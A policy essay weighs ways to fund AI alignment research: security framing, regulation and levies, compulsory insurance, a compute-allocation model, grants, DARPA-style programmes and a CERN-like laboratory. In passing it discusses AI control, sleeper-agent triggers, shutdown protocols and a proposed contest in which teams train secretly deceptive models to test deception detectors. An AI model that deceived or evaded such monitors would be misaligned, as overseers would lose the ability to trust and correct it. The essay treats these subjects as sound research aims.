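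Kraprayoon also cited a poll in which 32% of Americans trusted AI, and argued that low trust would slow adoption. Alignment research could raise trust if people mainly worry that AI is unreliable, but it would do little to reassure those who distrust AI because they fear for their jobs or dislike the companies that sell it.

Six weeks after the memo, in July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy, includes a section on "interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs". Its rationale is military usefulness. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict, and this makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The administration recommended three actions:

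- a technology programme led by DARPA, with CAISSI and the National Science Foundation, on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which is a model's resistance to deliberate attempts to make it fail;
- priority for the same subjects in the next national plan for AI research;
- a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security flaws.

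AI Forge now carries out the first of these. The recommendation resembles Kraprayoon's consortium, but the memo may not have influenced it, since officials may have settled the text earlier. The recommendation also came without a budget. Raj Korpan, writing for Brookings, objected that the administration was "gutting" the National Science Foundation while relying on it to deliver the plan.

### Which aims survive in security language

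The administration could adopt much of the alignment agenda without using the word "alignment" in its usual sense. Elsewhere in the Action Plan, the word refers to whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The table shows where several aims of alignment research appear in the security proposals.

| Aim | Security wording | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand why a model acts as it does | Predictability where lives are at stake | In the Action Plan's research programme |
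| Limit the harm a misbehaving model can do | "AI control systems" | In the Action Plan's research programme |
| Find hidden triggers | Elimination of "sleeper agents" | Requested by Rosenblatt and Berg, with foreign sabotage as a main worry |
| Ensure that a system can be shut down | "Verified shutdown protocols" | Requested by Rosenblatt and Berg |
| Prevent failures among interacting agents | Agent security | Requested by Kraprayoon; not named in the Action Plan's programme |
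| Align systems much more capable than people | None | Largely absent |

Control in particular has stayed on the US government's agenda. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the government's new Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control". Research on failures among agents has received less attention. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy institute, welcomed the DARPA programme but wanted it to add such research, because industry neglects it.

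AE Studio's editing shows how superintelligence can disappear from the argument. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) reworked the clean-energy essay, replacing solar power with the F-16 fighter and keeping almost the same proposals. The new version still presents alignment as useful, but it omits a footnote that called the ten methods "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for superintelligent systems, and another that allowed that a global pause might become plausible. It keeps a passing reference to existential threats and a footnote about RLHF's shortcomings. An Insurance Journal viewpoint, *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), found a similar omission in the government's plan. If officials judge projects by their usefulness to the armed forces, they have little reason to fund theory about systems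 that nobody has built.

Appeals to national strength could also discourage the sharing of alignment research. The clean-energy essay recommended sharing partial results openly, but Rosenblatt's June op-ed promised that whoever made the next breakthrough would "corner the alignment market". Companies in Kraprayoon's proposed consortium would keep full commercial rights to the results. If the United States kept a good alignment method secret, Chinese systems would be less safe than they could be, and their failures could harm Americans too.

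Describing alignment in security terms also raises the question of whose intentions a system should follow. Rosenblatt and Berg want AI that is "reliably steerable toward American strategic objectives". In 2026 the developer Anthropic refused a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use Anthropic's technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). Defense Undersecretary Emil Michael accused the company of wanting to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Research that makes models more obedient would help whoever gives them orders. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, takes the security risks seriously but warns that treating AI as a security matter could concentrate power in intelligence agencies or political appointees.

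Concern about national security also doesn't necessarily lead to alignment research. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) warns of large-scale malfunctions and of enemies planting hidden behaviour in American models. He recommends government testing, faster adoption, tighter export controls and plans for emergencies. He rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism" and doesn't ask for alignment research. An official who fully agreed with him about the danger could still spend the whole budget on other defences.

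Advocates may also have less reason to avoid discussing extinction than they had in early 2025. In figures from the pollster David Shor, which Zvi reproduces in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to them.

### If alignment pays, why should the state fund it?

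The objection that companies already have commercial reasons to align their products is especially strong here, because AE Studio's main example is a method that developers adopted without public money. Some researchers also think that existing methods have nearly solved the problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* disputes this view but reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

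One reply is that the alignment tax is what a company gives up by using a method, while public grants pay for finding it. Even a method with no alignment tax may be expensive to discover, and rivals may copy it as soon as it works. A negative tax would therefore make companies eager to adopt the results of research, but it might not make any of them eager to fund that research.

The other reply is that the problems companies profit from solving differ from the ones they neglect. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix chatbots that give bad service and cars that crash, because customers complain and courts award damages. They have less reason to pay for costly basic research on how models acquire new abilities, or on failures among many companies' agents for which nobody is clearly liable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, makes a similar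 distinction between present and future systems. It argues that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that the larger problem is still unsolved.

This reply weakens the promise that made the argument attractive to sceptics. Rosenblatt and Berg claim both that alignment research speeds up capabilities and that critical security problems "lack commercial importance". The claims can both be true if they describe different projects, but a project that would plainly improve next year's product has the weakest claim to a grant. AE Studio expects the two kinds of work to converge, because it thinks that developers, as they improve their models, will keep only alignment that also makes the models more capable. The ten studies don't test this hypothesis about future systems.

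The argument from national strength works best where the government is the customer. If the armed forces need more reliability than other buyers will pay for, they have to pay for it themselves, either through research grants or in the price of the systems. The Federation of American Scientists has urged the federal government to favour interpretable AI when it buys systems, which would give companies a commercial reason to do some of the neglected research. But this reasoning applies only to systems the government expects to buy. To win funding for research on far more advanced systems, advocates still need to persuade legislators that a catastrophe is possible.

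## The case for restricting or charging AI companies instead

Someone can accept that the world does too little alignment research and still think advocates should ask governments for laws rather than money. A law that slowed AI development would give researchers more time, and a law that charged developers for the research would spare taxpayers the cost. Some people also worry that politicians would fund research to avoid regulating.

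### Slowing development to buy time

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may soon automate AI research, after which AI's abilities could outgrow anyone's capacity to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

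In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) overstated the letter for CNN by describing it as a call to slow development. The letter asks for the ability to slow development, not for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this distinction allowed people to sign whether or not they think the time to slow down has come. The signatories disagree among themselves. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools for slowing development should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter is good evidence that many employees of AI developers want the option of slowing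 down, but weak evidence of support for any particular law.

The signatories wanted time to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but they didn't mention alignment research by name. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, was more explicit in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for using the extra time from slower development for safety research, according to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The news agency ANI listed three steps in the essay: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these is a research grant, but safety research would need funding to catch up during a slowdown.

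People who put regulation before research funding point out that advocates have few staff and few meetings with legislators, so a meeting used to ask for a research budget can't also be used to argue for a licensing law. They also think the main problem is developers' incentives rather than a lack of knowledge. A company racing its competitors may refuse to adopt a safety method that would delay its next model by three months, even if the government paid for the research that discovered it. In that case, research helps only if it shortens the delay or if a law requires the company to use the method.

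### Twice the time or twice the researchers

The best-developed reply is *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, a post by the people behind the open letter that compared AI safety spending with defence budgets. A reader of that letter had objected that stopping dangerous AI was a better aim than asking for money. The post concedes that time matters more than the number of researchers. Its figures fit a simple rule:

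alignment progress ∝ *T* × √*N*

Here *T* is the time left before AI far surpasses people, and *N* is the number of trained experts working on alignment. Doubling the experts multiplies progress by only about 1.4, because many of them will pursue the same ideas or wait for the same results. Doubling the time doubles progress and also lets new people finish training. If the number of experts doubles too, progress is multiplied by 2 × √2, or about 2.8. To get the same increase from funding alone, governments would need to pay for eight times as many experts.

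The post argues that more funding is still easier to ask for than a slowdown. It put spending on AI safety at up to $0.2 billion a year, so eight times as much would be up to $1.6 billion, compared with a US military budget of $800 billion. Doubling the time available for safety research might mean holding AI companies back by ten years, which would cost them $5 trillion in expected value. The companies would fight the delay, and the United States and China would both have to agree to it.

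These spending figures are out of date. Philanthropies alone expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, though for a wider range of work. Eight times that would be nearly $15 billion. The post also compares a moderate budget request with an extreme delay. Under the same rule, one extra year on a ten-year path would achieve as much as increasing the number of experts by a third.

An advocate choosing between campaigns also needs to know how likely each is to succeed. Under this rule, doubling the time adds about 180% to progress, and doubling the experts adds about 40%. A campaign to double funding would therefore have to be around four and a half times as likely to succeed to be the better use of the same effort. A gap that large seems plausible when the alternative is a ten-year delay, but it is much less obvious when the alternative is a shorter delay that developers' own employees might support.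 The square root is a guess, which the post calls a "spherical cow approximation", so the calculation is more useful for showing what the disagreement depends on than for settling it.

### Levies and required spending

Other critics of public funding argue that AI companies should pay to make AI safe, because the companies create the risk and expect to profit from the technology. The simplest way to do this is a levy on something a tax authority can measure, such as chips, computing or revenue, with the proceeds going to a research fund. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, should pay for safety research.

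*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* put four large technology companies' yearly spending on infrastructure, most of it for AI, at $235 billion. Even a 1% levy on that spending would raise $2.35 billion, more than philanthropies expect to give in 2026. A fund paid for this way would still count as direct funding. The levy would move the cost from taxpayers to companies, but they would have a much stronger reason to oppose it than to oppose an ordinary grant programme.

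A flat levy also does little to reward care. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout makes this criticism of the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates victims mainly out of a fixed tax on each barrel. An oil company pays the same tax whether or not it is careful, so Trout thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A research levy would likewise pay for safer methods without giving any developer a reason to use them.

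Governments could instead require each developer to spend a minimum amount on safety research, or to reserve a minimum share of its computing power for it. Bengio and colleagues' call for a third of research budgets to go to safety could become such a rule. Voluntary promises have been a poor substitute. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured to work on aligning superintelligence over four years, but it later disbanded the team responsible. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, commits them to monitoring, internal controls and independent audits but, as Gan points out, doesn't reserve any computing power for safety research.

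A legal minimum for safety research would be hard to enforce because each company decides which projects to call safety research. Inspectors can count chips, but they would also have to judge whether an experiment in making a model follow instructions was alignment research or product development. Companies' current figures wouldn't help them much. For example, Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety is based on best-effort labels for a single week. The law would also have to require publication, or companies could keep the results as trade secrets.

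### How compulsory insurance could pay for research

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to do research together. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that governments require a few frontier developers to insure themselves against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. (The insurer did not finance the paper.) Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. It couldn't buy this from its own subsidiary, as large companies often do, because a subsidiary would have no independent reason to demand more care.

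Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to write policies much above $500 million for such a new risk. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If developers didn't form one, governments would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at higher premiums.

A mutual pays claims out of its members' premiums, so its members save money if research makes a claim less likely. A mutual also solves much of the spillover problem. In the earlier example, none of the five developers would pay $10 million for research worth $4 million to each. A mutual that insured all five would gain $20 million and should be willing to pay. It would count the $30 million of harm to outsiders only to the extent that courts could make its members pay for it.

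The precedent is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators created an institute that inspects plants, conducts research and collects good practice. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only members of the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums. Since 1975 the law had required operators to share the cost of a major accident, but they would pay only after one happened. Operators formed the mutual only after they had suffered an accident and begun paying in advance. This suggests that a bill companies might have to pay someday motivates them less than a premium they pay every year, although the accident itself probably mattered more.

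The mutual's research budget could be substantial. Trout thinks insurers might charge 6–10% of the policy limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, five developers with $2 billion of cover each would pay a total of $1 billion a year. If the mutual spent a tenth of that on research, the budget would be $100 million a year.

An insurance mandate would fund a narrower range of research than a government could. Trout expects it to help research on AI control, tests for dangerous capabilities, and possibly interpretability. He doesn't expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products they cover, and he writes that "public grants remain essential" for exploratory research. Insurers' incentives also depend on liability law. If courts judge a developer by the industry's usual practice, a single insurer may want that practice to stay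 lax, since better methods would raise the standard all its customers must meet. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Insurers have also priced some catastrophes badly. They have coped fairly well with nuclear accidents, which they knew were possible, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures of the COVID-19 pandemic took them by surprise. Policy limits are a further problem. An insurer that provides $2 billion of cover loses the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $10 trillion catastrophe, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one.

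### Where the computing would come from

Research on frontier models needs computing as well as money, and a developer's chips are already in use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. The developer divides its computing into three shares:

*x* (capabilities research) + *s* (safety research) + *i* (customers) = 1

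At "full speed" the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Capability, *F*, takes 18 months to rise from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms the top human experts. The developer's total computing doubles every six months. Progress depends on the square root of the computing used for capabilities research, so halving the share for that research slows progress by 29% at first. Because total computing keeps growing, the cut delays *F* reaching 1 by only 4.1 months.

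Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the monthly risk of losing control of AI for good:

risk = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × *e*^(−*S*)

*h* is the danger of living with a system of a given capability for another month, and *k* is the danger of training a more capable one. Slower progress adds months of the first danger without adding to the second, but it also gives *S* longer to grow. A regulator tries to minimize the total risk without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months or reducing service to customers by more than a fixed amount.

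Gan's first proposition compares the safety gained from each source of computing. An extra unit of safety research produces the same knowledge wherever its chips come from. Taking them from capabilities research also gives researchers more time before each new capability arrives, and under Gan's main assumptions it reduces risk by 25% more than using chips from elsewhere. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes. If safety research produces no knowledge, moving chips out of capabilities research makes catastrophe more likely, because people live with dangerous systems for longer. In this model, the case for slowing down depends on somebody doing useful safety research in the meantime.

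The second proposition concerns how much service customers lose. Taking computing from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking it from capabilities research makes them wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become free once that research is finished. The better source therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If they could use 95% of all computing, each unit of lost service would reduce risk by 0.084 if the chips came from customers and by 0.062 if they came from capabilities research. If customers could never use more than their original 45%, the figure for capabilities research would rise to 0.111, making it the better source.

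The third proposition is that capabilities research should give up more chips as the sacrifice grows, because customers value their remaining chips more highly as they lose others. The fourth is that safety research should get the most chips, relative to customers, near the beginning, because knowledge gained early protects against all later danger. The table shows the main points at which Gan's answer changes.

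| Condition | Customers should supply the extra computing | Capabilities research should supply some too |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing customers can use after capabilities research ends | Above 63.5% | Below 63.5% |
| Service given up, if customers can use all the freed chips | Up to about 30% | Above about 30% |
| Original share of capabilities research | Below 42%, whatever customers can use later | Above 64%, whatever customers can use later |

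According to Anthropic's accounts, at most 27% of its spending on computing went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes that companies should make room for extra safety research by slowing capabilities work, not by reducing service to customers. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64%. OpenAI's share was only about half in 2025. The conclusion also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which Gan assumes and doesn't measure.

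If customers gave up 11.5% of their service during the 18 months, the safety share could rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety research early would lower it to 51%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance started at 25% instead, concentrating the research early would lower it to 14%. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts.

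The model has no prices, so it can't settle whether taxpayers or companies should pay. In the model, ordering a developer to give up computing would have the same effect on risk as buying it from the developer. Gan also considers a single developer with a fixed supply of chips, so the model doesn't cover a government that builds a computing centre for outside researchers. And it assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capabilities research, which is also the weak point of any rule requiring companies to devote a share of their resources to safety.

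### Whether funding delays regulation

A research programme lets a politician announce action on AI without forcing any company to change what it does. Ministers can also use it to delay rules, by saying they should wait for the results. Fox recommended his fund partly because he thought regulation was politically unachievable, and a government could accept the fund for the same reason and do nothing more. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan both recommended research on AI control and promised to remove regulation. This is weak evidence that research replaced regulation, because the administration would probably have opposed strict rules anyway.

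The history of tobacco shows how an industry can use research to delay regulation. In 1954 American cigarette companies responded to evidence about lung cancer by promising to fund research on smoking and health through a new committee. A federal judge found in 2006 that the committee and its successor had been part of a long effort to deceive the public. But research outside the industry's control helped bring about regulation. The US Surgeon General reviewed the evidence in 1964, and Congress required warning labels the next year. This history is a stronger argument for keeping AI developers from choosing the alignment research than for refusing to fund it.

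Government research has also preceded regulation in some cases and replaced it in others. In 1980 Congress created a ten-year research programme on acid rain, and for much of the decade the Reagan administration answered demands for emission limits with calls for more study. Congress passed strict limits in 1990. On climate change, President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets in 2001, then offered voluntary goals and research on cleaner technology. Congress has never passed a national carbon price. It is unclear in either case whether regulation would have come sooner without the research, since both presidents opposed regulation for other reasons.

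Public money can make later rules easier to pass if it creates groups that want them. In a 2015 paper in *Science*, "Winning coalitions for climate policy", Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued that support for renewable energy built up industries that then backed stronger climate policy. Alignment grants would probably create a weaker coalition. A solar company sells more panels when the government taxes coal, but an academic who studies interpretability gains little from a licensing law and may hope to work for a developer. Companies that sell safety tests or monitoring tools would gain more from one.

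*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* makes the more limited claim that spending now trains experts who will be available when systems are more dangerous, and makes larger alignment budgets seem normal later. Neither effect guarantees support for regulation. But the experts could help regulators write better rules, because a law can't sensibly require developers to use a reliable monitor for sabotage until somebody has shown that one works. Trout responds similarly to the worry that insurance would crowd out government regulation, noting that insurers have sometimes developed a safety technology and then lobbied for a law requiring it, as they did with the airbag.

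### What could go alongside public funding

People who want to slow AI development have a reason to support some public research. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for technical tools as well as agreements, and somebody has to develop ways to check whether a company or country is keeping to an agreed pace. They could also support alignment grants to make use of the time a slowdown would provide. They would have the strongest reason to object to funding if advocates gave up on a pacing law to win a grant, or if the grant paid for work that sped up capabilities.

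People who want AI companies to pay could accept a public fund if a levy on the companies replenished it. The government could start the fund with an ordinary appropriation and recover the money through the levy later, so that research didn't have to wait for a new tax. Another compromise would be the division Trout suggests, in which insurers finance research that makes current products safer and public grants pay for exploratory research.

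Legislators who fear that funding research will delay regulation could put grants and reporting duties in the same bill, or set a date by which a regulator must impose testing rules whether or not the researchers have finished. They could also keep developers off the panels that choose the projects. These conditions would make a funding bill harder to pass, which weakens the argument that money is easier to ask for than regulation.

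## Research funding models a government could copy

A government can fund alignment research by paying researchers in advance for work they propose, or by promising money to whoever delivers a result. Briefing slides from COSSA (2015), an association of American social science bodies, call the advance kind "push" funding and count both grants and tax credits as examples. They list one drawback, that governments may be bad at picking winners. That is a reasonable worry about grants, but with a tax credit, companies choose which research to fund.

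The funding models are easier to compare on a single problem, such as detecting when a frontier AI model knowingly gives a false answer or hides what it is doing. Researchers building such a detector have to read the model's activations, which an ordinary customer can't do, so they need either a copy of the model's weights or the developer's help. They also need enough computing power to run the model many thousands of times, and examples in which somebody already knows whether the model was deceiving, to tell correct alarms from false ones. They can practise on less advanced models whose weights anyone can download, but a detector that works on those may fail on a more capable system.

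### Grants chosen by peer review

Researchers propose projects to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), outside experts review them, and a programme officer recommends which to fund. NSF weighs the reviews alongside other factors, such as whether a risky project might transform its field, and tries to answer applicants within six months. NSF funded 26% of proposals in the 2021 fiscal year, according to FASEB, a federation of biology societies. If a project fails, the public loses the grant money and the researcher has less to show in the next application, which gives researchers a reason to propose low-risk projects.

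Most of the evidence on whether reviewers choose well comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Among more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, projects with better review scores produced more papers, citations and patents, even when economists compared applicants with similar records. A later analysis, reported by Grens in *NIH Grant Reviews Don’t Predict Success*, reached the opposite conclusion, but it covered only funded projects with scores in the top fifth. Both results could be right, because reviewers may be able to tell strong proposals from weak ones without being able to rank the strong ones. That ranking matters a lot when an agency can fund only a fifth or a quarter of applicants. Both analyses also judged projects largely by papers and citations, which don't show whether an alignment tool such as a deception detector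 works.

Agencies that average reviewers' scores and fund the highest will also tend to reject novel ideas, which are less likely to get consistently high ratings (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023, *Choose Your Moments*). A routine project scored 7, 7 and 7 beats an unusual one scored 10, 9 and 1, even though two of the three reviewers thought the unusual one was much better. This matters for alignment, where experts disagree about which approaches have any chance of working.

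The NSF relaxed its peer review requirements in December 2025. Its staff now need only two outside reviews instead of three, and panels are optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. The University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process* says the aim was to give programme officers more flexibility and get money out faster. But there are fewer officers to use that flexibility. Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*, reported that the agency had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier. The NSF's board also wants it to pursue bolder research and encourage people to verify earlier results, according to NSF. Verification would be useful in alignment, because one success by a detector's inventors is not enough reason to rely on it.

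A peer-reviewed grant would suit an academic group with a new idea about what deception looks like inside a model. The group could try the idea on a downloadable model, publish the result and train two or three doctoral students. It couldn't do work that needed a frontier model, because the NSF can pay salaries but can't provide a company's weights. The group would also wait six months for a decision, and by then the model it had planned to study might be out of date.

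### What an application costs

Applying for grants uses up some of the research time that the grants are supposed to fund. Alignment researchers discussing whether government money is worth applying for often cite two figures for the time spent on each proposal: 34 working days in Australia, and 116 hours for the lead investigator plus 55 for co-investigators in the United States. Both figures appear in the original studies, but they are easy to misread.

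Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed 285 researchers who had applied to Australia's main funder of medical research. Each proposal took an average of 34 working days of the team's combined time, with new proposals taking 38 days and resubmissions 28. Lead researchers spent 27 days on a new proposal. The 3,727 proposals submitted that year took an estimated 550 working years and cost AU$66 million in salaries, about 14% of the scheme's AU$458 million budget. Only 731 proposals succeeded, so applicants spent about 173 working days for each funded project. Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win funding. The respondents volunteered and estimated their time from memory, but they did so before they knew the results, so disappointment can't have inflated the figures.

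The American figures come from *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), which surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists. The 55 hours are the total for all co-investigators, so a whole proposal took 171 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days. Here too, spending more time on a proposal made no difference to its success. The same survey shows how low success rates discourage applicants. If each application independently has a probability *p* of success, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 20% success rate, 51% of people who apply once a year will have won no funding after three years.

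In practice, the chances of winning a grant aren't independent of past success. Of the 35 researchers in the survey who had won a grant in the previous three years, 17 won another in 2012, compared with only one of the 15 without a recent grant. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern holds more widely, it would hurt a young field in which many good researchers have never held a government grant.

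The most recent figures are British. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, added up the time of applicants, reviewers and panel members for four schemes run by two research councils, then allowed for the applications that fail:

cost as a share of funding = (cost of one application ÷ average grant) ÷ success rate

The average application cost £24,445 and requested £849,030, and 23% of applications succeeded. The total cost of applications, including the failed ones, was therefore about 13% of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89% of that cost. Only 11% of the people surveyed replied, so the 13% is approximate, though it is close to the Australian figure.

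The formula shows why long forms are a poor fit for small grants. If an application for £200,000 cost as much and had the same chance of success, the process would use up 53% of the value of the funding. Some of the time is well spent, though. In the British survey, 80% of applicants said writing the proposal had sharpened their thinking, and 85% said it had helped them find collaborators.

Shorter application forms can speed up funding decisions without reducing the time researchers spend per dollar awarded. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian health research scheme whose applicants spent about seven days on a proposal and got an answer in six to eight weeks. The scheme funded only 21 of 228 eligible applications, with grants averaging about AU$57,000, so applicants together spent about 1.3 days for every AU$1,000 awarded.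 The figure was less than 0.3 days in the larger and slower scheme that Herbert and colleagues studied. For urgent alignment work, faster decisions may justify the extra time. A government that also wants to save researchers' time would have to fund a larger share of applications or give bigger grants.

### Programmes run by one manager

At DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a programme manager has much of the power that reviewers have elsewhere. The manager, usually hired for three to five years, picks a problem, chooses several teams to work on it, sets them tests and can stop paying those that fall behind. Britain copied this model in its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022 with an initial £800 million. To let ARIA move faster, Parliament exempted it from freedom-of-information law and the usual procurement rules. Taxpayers pay for failed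 projects, as they do with ordinary grants, but a manager who expects most projects to fail has less reason to avoid risky ones.

*Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022), from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, argues that research goes better when the people who design it also control the money. It cites Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, who said this was a large part of why DARPA's model works. The paper goes further and says there is "little question" that privately managed research is more efficient than government-managed research. That claim is too strong, because DARPA is itself a government agency, and private organisations choose different problems and people, so a simple comparison of results can't isolate the effect of who manages the money.

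DARPA's famous successes, such as the network that became the internet, are weak evidence for its funding model because people remember them and forget the failures. The evidence on ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, is better. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Energy*, Anna Goldstein and colleagues found that start-ups funded by ARPA-E later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar clean-energy companies, but had no clear advantage in surviving or raising private money. Goldstein and Michael Kearney also found that ARPA-E's managers tended to favour proposals that divided reviewers, which selection by average score would reject.

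A manager could run research on the deception problem as a contest between teams. One team would train models to deceive in ways it kept secret, and four others would build detectors. After nine months the manager would drop the two weakest methods and move their money to the strongest. AI Forge, the joint DARPA and NSF programme, could run a contest like this.

The manager still couldn't force a frontier developer to take part. Finding a manager might be just as hard, since anyone qualified to judge the work could earn far more at a developer. And if the manager is wrong about what deception looks like inside a model, all the teams may spend three years looking for the wrong thing. A government could reduce that risk by appointing two managers who disagree about what to look for.

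### Government laboratories

A government can also employ the researchers itself in a public laboratory, as the UK AI Security Institute does for part of its work. Officials and the laboratory's directors choose the projects. An existing laboratory can start new work in weeks because it doesn't have to wait for applications, but building a new one takes years. Closing a laboratory that has stopped being useful is politically difficult, so the public may keep paying for it for a long time.

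For research on detecting deception, the main advantage of a government laboratory is that developers may trust it with things they would not give a university, such as confidential weights or details of how they trained a model. It can also run the experiments in secure buildings. However, outsiders may never see the results, and if access depends on a developer's goodwill, the laboratory has a reason to soften its findings.

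Pay is the other difficulty. The main pay scale for US federal employees stops a little below $200,000 a year, and senior researchers at frontier developers can earn several times that. One way around the federal scale is to employ researchers through contractors, which already run 16 of the 17 Department of Energy national laboratories, but even contractors would struggle to match the shares that developers offer.

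The nuclear weapons laboratories have had to vouch for systems they cannot fully test, a problem that resembles alignment. For decades after the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories' directors reported every year on whether the weapons would still work, using simulations, tests of components and inspections of ageing parts. They could do this because they had data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions and a good theory of the physics. Alignment researchers have neither for systems more capable than people. Still, the example suggests that when no single experiment can settle a question, it helps to have permanent staff who remember earlier work, and short grants are a poor way to keep such staff together.

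### A CERN for alignment

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 member states and now has about twice as many. Each pays roughly in proportion to its national income. The members' representatives approve the big machines, and committees of physicists choose the experiments. Members share the cost of any failure, so none loses very much. But decisions are slow. The members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, it started up in 2008, and physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

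Massimo Florio and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the Large Hadron Collider had about a 90% chance of being worth its cost. Most of the benefits they counted were side effects, such as the training of young researchers and better technology at its suppliers. An alignment laboratory might well produce similar side effects, but these would be a poor reason to build one if its research failed.

CERN also shows that states will sometimes pay for knowledge that everybody else gets free, even though small countries have a reason to let others pay. Members get contracts for their companies, jobs for their physicists and a say in how CERN uses a machine that none of them could easily afford alone. An alignment laboratory could offer its members the same kinds of benefits through a shared computing centre. Canada and Germany's joint support for LawZero is a much smaller step in that direction.

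At such a centre, researchers could train a family of models from scratch, deliberately teaching some of them to deceive, and keep a full record of what each model had learned. Scientists from every member state could then test their deception detectors on models with a known history. This would be better than studying a finished commercial model whose developer keeps its training secret.

The comparison with CERN fails because an international AI laboratory might need to keep its work secret. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Its members can easily accept these terms because discoveries in particle physics have little direct commercial or military value. A frontier AI model is valuable to both companies and armies. If the laboratory trained one, its members would argue over who could use it, and a staff drawn from two dozen countries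 would make the weights hard to protect. If it used only smaller models to avoid these problems, its detectors would remain untested on the systems that matter most. A treaty could also take so long to negotiate that, if some researchers' forecasts are right, AI would be able to automate their work first.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

A sponsor that offers a prize lets anyone compete using any method and pays only if one works. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course of about 140 miles. The best entry covered just over seven miles, so DARPA paid nobody. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's team won $2 million. Competitors bear the cost of failure, which saves the sponsor money but keeps out teams that can't pay for years of work in advance.

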